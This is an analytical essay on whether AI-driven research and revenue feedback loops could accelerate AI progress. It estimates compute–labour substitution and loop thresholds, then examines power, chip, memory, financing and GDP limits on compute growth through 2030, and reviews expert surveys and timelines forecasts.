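They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. This version uses research compute divided by training compute, which is the number of frontier-size experiments a laboratory can run. The change adds a term for training compute to the equation, and the estimate of $\sigma$ falls to −0.10. A negative $\sigma$ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

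A made-up example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by using 100 times as much research compute per employee. It has substituted compute for labour, and $\sigma$ is 2. Now suppose that its largest training run also grew 100-fold. A frontier-size experiment then needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. If the laboratory still runs as many of these experiments per employee as before, it hasn't replaced any of them with cheaper labour, and $\sigma$ is 0.

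Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Data or method | $\sigma$ with compute as the input | $\sigma$ with frontier-size experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted using local wage levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

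The values in the right-hand column are consistently near or below zero. The left-hand values are less stable, and a different measure of the price of compute is enough to push them below 1.

The consistency on the right is less reassuring than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most firms and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. This assumption holds the number of frontier-size experiments constant. They warn that the result could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed, though a constant ratio other than a third would do no harm. Their wage data for many years come from job advertisements and similar sources, and their headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff.

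If $\sigma$ is above 1, plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce compute, and a loop on fixed chips accelerates whenever the return to research is above 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, compute caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. For example, with $\sigma$ at 0.5 and equal weight on both inputs, an infinite number of researchers would only double research effort. With $\sigma$ below 1, the loop could accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. Human researchers would then already be producing an acceleration without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

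The borderline case, $\sigma = 1$, is also unfavourable. From OpenAI's 2024 budget, Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending and labour for one-third. If compute is fixed, only labour can grow, so the return to research falls to a third of its value. Even the estimate for language models drops from 1.9 to about 0.6.

Better algorithms don't automatically remove the compute bottleneck, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but also raise the effective compute of the frontier model that experiments have to match. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of frontier-size experiments stays the same. Researchers can ease the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. But human researchers already extrapolate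 like this, so AI would have to keep getting better at it for the bottleneck to keep easing.

Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that could settle much of this by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. If teams with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many improvements, compute would be a weak bottleneck. Researchers would also have to check that improvements found in small runs still work in large ones, which requires a frontier-size training run that few organisations can afford. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

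### How close the software loop is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for $\sigma$ by asking how much each improvement in AI has raised research effort as a whole. They combine people, experimental compute and AI researchers into one measure of effort. The software loop then accelerates if

$$\underbrace{r}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{R,C}}_{\text{extra effort per ECI point}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\text{ECI points per unit of log efficiency}} > 1.$$

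To estimate the return, they assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff and experimental compute at the leading laboratories have each roughly tripled too, so $r = \ln 3 / \ln 3 = 1$. For the last term, they use the slope of 6.5 from scaling studies. The middle term therefore has to exceed $1/6.5 = 0.154$, so each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic about 15 percent more productive at research.

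The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, this is

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087,$$

or about 9 percent a point. Multiplying the three terms gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, a little over half of what acceleration requires. In other words, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points, which raises research effort by about 48 percent. With a return of 1, effort would have to double just to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

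Each input is uncertain, and this table changes them one or two at a time:

| Assumption | Needed per point | Estimated per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| True productivity gain is 2.7-fold, not fourfold | 15% | 6% | 0.40 |
| Fourfold gain applies only to labour, a third of effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| Research effort grows 5× a year, not 3× | 23% | 9% | 0.38 |
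| Slope is 4.0, not 6.5 | 25% | 9% | 0.35 |
| Algorithms improve 10× a year, not 3× | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Algorithms improve 10× a year and slope is 4.0 | 12% | 9% | 0.73 |

The 2.7-fold gain comes from the survey answers, corrected for the overestimate that METR found in its 2025 trial. The third row matters because a researcher who works four times as fast still has to wait for experiments.

Only Epoch AI's recent central estimate, a tenfold improvement in algorithms, puts the loop above 1, and that estimate is inconsistent with a slope of 6.5. Together they would mean that better algorithms alone add 15 ECI points a year, but the best score has risen by only 14 points a year from all causes. If algorithms were responsible for all 14 points, the threshold would be $\ln 3 / 14$, or about 8 percent per point, and the loop would be just above it if the fourfold gain were real. If algorithms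 account for half the rise, the threshold returns to about 16 percent.

Another weakness of the fourfold figure is that staff gave it for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the distance to Opus 4.8, so the numerator and denominator belong to different models.

Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and OpenAI's surge in internal coding also suggests AI has become more valuable to research. An average over 16 points would hide such a rise. If the effect of an extra point grew linearly from zero at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average would still be 9 percent, but the latest point would add about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. With the 2.7-fold gain, the latest point would add about 12 percent, which is not enough to exceed it.

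Chan and colleagues also conclude that the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues' calculation for this, so it isn't separate evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the effect without asking researchers how productive they feel. Data on the trade-off between training and inference imply that one extra ECI point is equivalent to running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the effect on total research effort. At 30 percent, the loop passes the threshold only if AI researchers take up more than half of research spending. At 15 percent, it falls just short even if they take up all of it. No laboratory publishes that share, and the trade-off data date from 2023, before reasoning models.

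### A rough estimate for the revenue loop

No comparable published estimate exists for the revenue loop, so the figures below are the author's own rough calculation. They use the middle of the growth rates that 80,000 Hours cites for the leading firms, which are 4.5-fold a year for revenue and 3.5-fold for compute. Dividing one logarithm by the other gives

$$\frac{\ln 4.5}{\ln 3.5} \approx 1.2.$$

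Taken literally, 1 percent more compute brings in 1.2 percent more revenue, and a loop that spent all its revenue on compute would accelerate. But algorithms were improving too. If they became three times as efficient each year, effective compute grew 3.5 × 3 = 10.5-fold, and the elasticity falls to

$$\frac{\ln 4.5}{\ln 10.5} \approx 0.64.$$

Doubling compute with the same algorithms would then raise revenue by only 56 percent. The higher estimate attributes to compute all the revenue growth that came from better algorithms. The lower one assumes that algorithms improve independently of revenue, although firms fund that work partly out of revenue. With the threefold revenue growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the two estimates would fall to about 0.88 and 0.47.

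These numbers can also be used in the theory section's condition for the combined loops. The software loop contributes 0.56, and revenue spent on training compute contributes 0.64. Revenue spent on research compute adds about 0.43, which is 0.64 times compute's two-thirds share of research effort. The total is 1.6, well above the threshold. But if the fourfold productivity gain applies only to labour, and better AI caused only half of the revenue growth, the total is about 0.7. Today's data therefore don't settle whether the combined loops are above or below the threshold. Both totals also ignore how firms' own purchases affect the price of compute.

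Neither 1.2 nor 0.64 is a causal estimate. Firms buy chips, often with investors' money, because they expect sales, so expected revenue causes compute growth as well as the reverse. They also need chips to serve new customers, so revenue and compute would rise together even if the models never improved. Both series have also grown steeply and fairly steadily, so they contain little more information than their average growth rates, much like the figures for US productivity.

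The ratio also differs between companies. It is near 1 for OpenAI, whose revenue and capacity have grown at about the same rate. For Anthropic, it is about 1.5 over the past year, using spending as a proxy for compute. But Anthropic won some of its new revenue from rivals, and the industry as a whole can't grow that way.

Firms already hold most of the data that would improve these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of their models since 2024 and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI inference. To estimate the revenue loop, the researchers would need more frequent revenue figures and evidence on how the cost of raising money changes when a better model comes out. Revenue broken down by model and by customer would also show how much more existing customers spend after an upgrade. Better still, a firm could offer a new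 model to a randomly chosen half of its business customers a month early and compare what the two halves spend. This would directly measure the effect of capability on revenue, though only over a month and only for existing customers.

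## Projections: how long compute can keep doubling

The revenue loop needs a growing supply of chips, and the software loop may need one too if experiments are its bottleneck. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined what could stop training runs from growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest run that each limit would allow by 2030:

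| Limit | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power across linked US sites | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chip production | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Training data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Delays in moving data between chips | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected electric power to be the first limit and chip production the second. It left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

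The forecast has held up so far. Grok 4's training run in mid-2025 was about five times as large as it needed to be to stay on track for the 2030 figure, assuming steady fourfold growth a year. From there, threefold growth a year would be enough to reach that figure. But if there has been no larger run since, the largest run now has to grow more than fourfold a year to reach it.

### Electric power

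Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s with a peak demand of 27 megawatts. A 2030 run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama's. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient per watt, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

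Later estimates are similar. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI project that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* cites another Epoch AI projection, that the leading system in June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts.

The 2024 study projected that sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030 and sites above 10 gigawatts unlikely. The largest site is now close to 1 gigawatt, and the record has been doubling every ten months. At that rate it would pass 5 gigawatts in late 2028 and 10 gigawatts in the second half of 2029, so either the study's projection was too low or the trend will not last. Known plans suggest some slowing. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but if computing power at the largest site kept doubling every seven months,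 it would reach about 6 million by then. Another company could still build a larger site, and firms can link several sites for one training run.

The study was probably too pessimistic about total supply. It assumed that AI data centres in North America would grow by about 47 percent a year from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023. At that rate, they would reach 8 gigawatts by mid-2026. According to Epoch AI, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide by then, most of it presumably in the United States.

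Delays are a bigger obstacle to getting enough power than cost is. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that building and fuelling gas plants for a training run would add about 20 percent to the cost of the chips, rising to 40 percent by 2030 because each dollar would buy chips that use more power. But a US transmission line takes about ten years to complete, new power stations wait an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive.

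Developers can avoid some of these delays by generating power on site, since gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a second-hand summary of the chip analyst Dylan Patel's views, gives his estimate that the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year. The country has added power this fast before, averaging 25 gigawatts of new gas power a year between 2000 and 2010.

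Whether 20 gigawatts a year is enough depends on how fast compute grows. If American AI data centres use 21 gigawatts today and chips do 40 percent more calculation per watt each year, doubling compute every year would take 9 more gigawatts in 2027, 13 in 2028, 18 in 2029 and 26 in 2030. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would take about 30 more as early as 2028. Power could therefore support yearly doubling until about 2029 if AI got nearly all the new supply.

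### Chip factories and memory

In 2024, the step that most limited chip production was packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, was more than doubling its packaging capacity within a year and planned to increase it by 60 percent a year through 2026. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. In its median projection, one developer could train on the equivalent of about 100 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030. If that developer had a fifth of the world's chips and used 80 percent of them for training, there would have to be the equivalent of about 625 million H100s worldwide.

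If the stock doubled every year from the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, it would reach 640 million by the end of 2030. Yearly doubling therefore about matches the study's estimate of what factories could support, and the stock has recently grown faster than that. Individual suppliers can still expand very quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

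Some of this growth comes from switching factories from other products to AI chips, and that source will run out. The H100s planned for 2024 needed about 5 percent of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips. Second Thoughts reports a common view that AI will use most of the world's advanced chip production by 2030. After that, growth would have to come from new factories and better chips. Epoch AI's 2024 study expected production of the most advanced wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, to grow by 5 to 20 percent a year. Even at 20 percent, each wafer would have to provide two-thirds more computing power every year for total computing power to double annually.

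Memory may run short earlier. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Second Thoughts cites an analyst who expects AI to take more than half of the world's DRAM capacity in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. If AI then took all the rest, AI's supply would rise by only 45 percent. From about 2028, the supply of memory for AI could grow little faster than total DRAM capacity.

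One forecast in the 2024 study projected that production of high-bandwidth memory would grow 45 percent a year until 2028. For compute to double every year with that much memory, each unit of memory would have to support 38 percent more calculation every year. AI agents make this harder because they use memory heavily. But memory makers have a strong reason to expand production, since a memory shortage has already raised the prices of laptops and phones.

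### Construction time and local opposition

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. A company that wants to double its compute every year therefore has to start building for more than four times its current needs.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, argues that these delays grow with the size of the investment:

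| Investment in compute | What it requires | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. Epoch AI expected investors to expand in stages and wait for the results of each stage before paying for the next, so longer delays would slow growth. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. With the longer delays, Epoch AI expected it to reach that value around 2035.

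Investors have been less patient than the argument assumes. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed contracts worth many times their revenue, and chip sales haven't clearly slowed since the article appeared. Some builders have also beaten the usual times. Elon Musk's company, for example, finished the first stage of Colossus 1 in 122 days. But the lead time in the table's last row is hard to avoid, so for a chip factory to open in 2031, a company has to decide to build it now.

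Local opposition has had a small effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion of cancelled projects over three years. The $85 billion is about 6 percent of the $1.4 trillion that the four largest buyers will have invested between 2024 and 2026, and some of the projects may have moved elsewhere. Companies also dispute who should pay for the grid. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal avoided shared costs. Political opposition does not set a date by which growth must stop, but a broad ban on new data centres could stop it sooner than any physical shortage.

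### The cost of doubling until 2030

The four largest buyers plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. If the compute they buy each year grows by a factor $g$, and a dollar buys 49 percent more computing power every year, their spending in 2030 is

$$740 \times \left(\frac{g}{1.49}\right)^4 \text{ billion dollars}.$$

This table also gives the result for chips that improve by 30 percent a year, closer to the long-run average:

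| Growth in compute bought | Chips improve 49% a year | Chips improve 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | $2.4 trillion | $4.1 trillion |
| 2.5× a year | $5.9 trillion | $10.1 trillion |

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and American companies earn roughly $4 trillion a year in profit before tax. Spending of $2.4 trillion a year would equal 2 percent of world output and 60 percent of those profits. Spending of $5.9 trillion would equal 5 percent of output and about one and a half times the profits. Companies can borrow to invest more than their profits for a while, but $5.9 trillion a year would take a large share of the world's savings.

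These calculations treat all capital expenditure as spending on AI chips, although some of it pays for land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary cloud computing. Buildings and power don't get cheaper as fast as chips do. If they make up 40 percent of spending and their cost rises with electricity use, doubling would cost about $2.7 trillion in 2030 instead of $2.4 trillion. The calculations also leave out other buyers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts all AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year, and starting from that total would raise every figure in the table by about a third.

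Financial analysts don't expect spending to grow fast enough for compute to keep doubling every year. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, reports a consensus that the largest cloud companies will spend about 3 percent of US GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029, or roughly $1 trillion a year. Yearly doubling would require about $1.8 trillion in 2029. If spending follows the consensus, purchases of compute would grow only about as fast as chips improve, doubling roughly every 20 months. Still, the four companies raised their spending plans for 2026 by about $90 billion between January and October, so current forecasts may again be too low.

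For comparison, Slok notes that US investment in telecoms peaked at 1.2 percent of GDP in 2000, just before a crash, and housing investment peaked at 6.6 percent in 2005. If all the spending counted against the US economy, $2.4 trillion would be nearly 8 percent of present GDP, more than housing investment at its peak.

### Whether lenders will provide the money

The Information reports that capital has become the main bottleneck. Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimates that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion, and McKinsey projects that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. The Information combines these figures to get a total of nearly $7 trillion. The doubling path in the table would cost a similar amount, $6.5 trillion from 2027 to 2030.

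Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) disagrees about the near future. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic. Anthropic announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders arranged much of the money before that revenue rose sharply. They were therefore willing to finance capacity well before customers had shown they would use it.

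The terms suggest that the lenders accepted only a small part of the risk that Anthropic would default. Broadcom backed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion for chips against such a default, so only about an eighth of the money depended directly on Anthropic and the resale value of its chips. Most of the backed debt pays 5.75 percent interest. The remaining $4.5 billion pays 8.5 percent, partly because its lenders are repaid last.

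Broadcom and its financial partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's price of up to $35 billion per gigawatt, the chips would cost about $700 billion. Lenders would have to rely on far larger promises from Broadcom or accept much more of the risk themselves. Anthropic is also a favourable case because its revenue has grown faster than its rivals'. Epoch AI's conclusion that finance won't be the immediate limit seems right for the next year or two, but we can't infer much from it about 2030.

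Compute growth could end much sooner if companies or investors lose confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut investment sharply if it doesn't bring in revenue. Further progress would then depend more on better algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects growth to continue until 2030 but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not.

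### Running out of GDP

Investment in AI can't exceed the size of the whole economy, however confident investors are. Productivity may not grow fast enough to support ever larger investment, in which case "we 'run out of GDP'". Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best arguments against acceleration and credit it to a forthcoming essay by co-author Basil Halperin.

Based on the numbers above and economic growth of 3 percent a year, the four companies' spending would pass 10 percent of world output around 2032 if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or around 2037 if it doubles each year. The exact ceiling doesn't matter much, because even on the slower path spending would rise from 5 to 10 percent of output within about three years.

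Once spending reaches its ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the economy, or about 3 percent a year. With chips improving 49 percent a year, the compute bought would grow 1.53-fold a year (1.03 × 1.49) and double every 19 months. Capability would keep rising, but more slowly. On the steeper estimate from scaling studies, it would gain only 2.8 ECI points a year, compared with 10.5 when training compute grows fivefold a year.

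The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a much earlier slowdown. It argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so progress comparable to that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

AI might avoid the ceiling by making the economy grow faster, through the loop of output and reinvestment that the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and other writers on growth describe. But the economy would have to grow 34 percent a year for spending to support yearly doubling of compute without taking a larger share of output.

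Nothing like that has begun. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. A rise of that size in world output would be about $1 trillion a year. Doubling would require the four companies to spend about $1 trillion a year more in 2029 than in 2026, so all the extra output would have to go into their data centres.

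AI revenue can also grow without faster GDP growth if businesses pay for AI in place of workers. Wages are about half of world output, or $60 trillion, so $5.9 trillion of investment would equal about a tenth of wages. This revenue could sustain the growth in compute for some years past 2030, but investment would still reach a ceiling later. The reply that faster GDP growth could fund the investment therefore works only if AI transforms the wider economy within roughly a decade, and investors must pay for most of the build-out before they know whether it will.

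### Earlier predictions of a halt

The researcher Ryan Carey made a similar argument in 2018, when training compute for the largest systems was doubling every three and a half months. The computing power that a dollar bought was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly, so most of the increase had to come from larger budgets. *On AI and Compute*, an essay from March 2019, applies Carey's reasoning and concludes that even companies as large as Google and Amazon could sustain the trend for at most about two and a half more years, until late 2021.

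That trend ended sooner than the essay allowed. If it had continued from AlphaGo Zero, it would have produced a training run of about $1.5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP by October 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year, used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly 1/750 as much.

Growth continued, however, because companies kept raising their training budgets. The essay predicted that companies would hesitate because AI would have to displace their other research, and it cited Google's research budget of over $20 billion as a measure of what was affordable. It didn't predict that AI products would sell well enough to attract hundreds of billions of dollars from outside those budgets.

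Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Carey's, was more pessimistic. He argued that if recent progress had needed such huge increases in compute, then compute did less for AI than people had thought, and progress couldn't continue at that pace. But models kept improving quickly even as compute grew more slowly. Better algorithms and data probably made up for some of the slowdown, and language models turned out to be a much better use of compute than programs that play Go.

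These cases suggest treating "this growth rate can't last" and "growth will stop" as separate predictions. Predictions that growth would slow have a good record. Growth in training compute fell from tenfold a year to fivefold, and growth in chip sales fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold. Predictions that growth would stop have done badly, because each time investors have found more money than the forecasters thought possible. Any date given here for the end of yearly doubling therefore calls for caution. But investors can't keep finding more money forever, since Carey's limit was a company's research budget and the next one is a noticeable share of the world economy.

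### How much a slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency follows Jones's equation, but with experimental compute in place of researchers, so it soon grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training compute and experimental compute grow in proportion. The growth rate of the time horizon, $g_h$, is then

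$$g_h = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which 1 percent more training compute lengthens the time horizon. Since both compute and time horizons grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, they infer that $\gamma$ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. It assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate and that chips keep improving as before. Under these assumptions, models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

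A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone that was due in 2029 arrives in 2030, and one due in 2033 arrives in 2038.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether $\gamma$ is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope fitted 30 measurements well ($R^2 = 0.91$, or 0.95 after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute). They estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by 37 percent. The gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. When they allowed for this, the delays grew, from two years to seven for a one-week time horizon.

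The model's most important assumption is that researchers, human or artificial, make no difference to algorithmic progress. This rules out a software loop, so the model can't be evidence against one. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent. Adding AI researchers who could substitute for experiments might change the result completely.

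*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives some reason to doubt the assumption. It collects past algorithmic innovations, counts how many of them developers could have found under various caps on compute, and concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But developers also have to use what they find, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the most valuable methods help mainly in large training runs, which a cap would also prevent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

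The model's dates are also becoming outdated. OpenAI has greatly increased its spending plans since the projections of September 2025, which may postpone the slowdown. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours, less than four doublings short of a working month of about 167 hours. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, AI systems would reach that length around the middle of 2028, before a slowdown that began that year had much effect. The model is more useful for its general result, that a slowdown mostly delays the capabilities AI still lacks when the slowdown begins.

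### Whether AI loosens the limits

AI could ease these limits by designing better chips, speeding up construction or saving energy. The closest measured gains come from software that gets more out of existing chips, such as OpenAI's 20 percent cut in serving costs. If the saving came entirely from using fewer chips, the same chips could serve 25 percent more customers. With compute doubling every year, OpenAI would otherwise have waited about four months for that much extra capacity.

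The gain is useful but happens only once. AI would have to find three savings of this size every year to replace the yearly doubling of chips. In METR's NanoGPT test, the best agent achieved a 1.5 percent speed-up on code that people had already heavily optimised. That equals the gain from about eight days of chip growth at the same yearly doubling rate.

The physical limits are harder for AI to affect. Epoch AI's article on lead times suggests that robots could speed up construction and AI could improve project designs, but calls both ideas very speculative. Second Thoughts predicts that AI will help design more efficient chips over the next few years, which would ease the limits on both power and chip supply. But even much better chips would still need packaging and memory, the parts of the supply chain most likely to run short before 2030.

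## Forecasts and surveys

In November 2026, forecasts ranged from a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human expert) within a year to a median of 2040 for full automation. They differed partly because forecasters were answering different questions. Some forecasts give the chance that AI takes over AI research, while others give the chance that progress speeds up once it has. Many also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

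### What the surveys asked

In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) questioned 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 "superforecasters", who have excellent records on general forecasting questions. METR asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

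Tripling the pace of progress would be difficult. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, the rate used earlier for Anthropic, tripling that pace on a logarithmic scale means growing 3,375-fold a year. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to speed up much and expected post-training to accelerate most. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, algorithms would have to improve 675-fold a year, about six times their old pace on the same scale.

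The last two-year period that counts starts in January 2027. If the whole frontier started 2027 at twice the old pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, and accelerated steadily, it would have to reach four times the old pace by the end of 2028 to average three times that pace.

METR also asked what would change participants' minds. On the assumption that AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5 percent. Success at day-long research tasks would have changed both groups' forecasts little, because many participants already expected it by 2027. The groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, the experts' median was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. METR warns that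 some of these medians are fragile because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them a broader question about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A little over half gave the argument at least an "about even" chance of being broadly correct. Because the question assumes that AI has already automated research, the answers reflect views about returns to research, not about when that automation will happen.

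The same survey shows how much forecasts can depend on a question's wording. Researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, the date for even odds was 2116.

### Forecasts that assume automated research

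In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden also start from fully automated AI research, but they hold the stock of chips fixed. They estimate a 60 percent chance that AI would then advance in one year by more than three years' worth of progress at the recent pace, and a 20 percent chance that it would advance by more than ten years' worth. Their model varies the initial boost from automation, the return to research (how quickly ideas get harder to find), and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. The return to research affects the results most.

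The overall probability is each of these figures multiplied by the chance that automation happens at all. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. If the estimates are taken at face value, there is a 36 percent chance (0.6 × 0.6) that research is automated by then and goes on to produce three years of progress in one year, and a 12 percent chance (0.6 × 0.2) that it goes on to produce ten years of progress in one year.

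Clark may have become more confident since. In October, the Indian news outlet Patrika reported that he thinks AI could be improving itself by 2027, and Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 477* that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". His 60 percent forecast is about automating research, and it could come true even if the loop doesn't accelerate afterwards.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also campaigns for a slowdown, gives some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial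 deliberate slowdown.

In August, the AI Futures Project was still forecasting mainly from three trends: METR's time horizon, the leading company's revenue, and how much AI speeds up software engineers. For the last trend, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, assumed that engineers already worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that a company could do without human engineers once the speed-up reached 20-fold. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time of three and a half months, which would move the date to November 2027.

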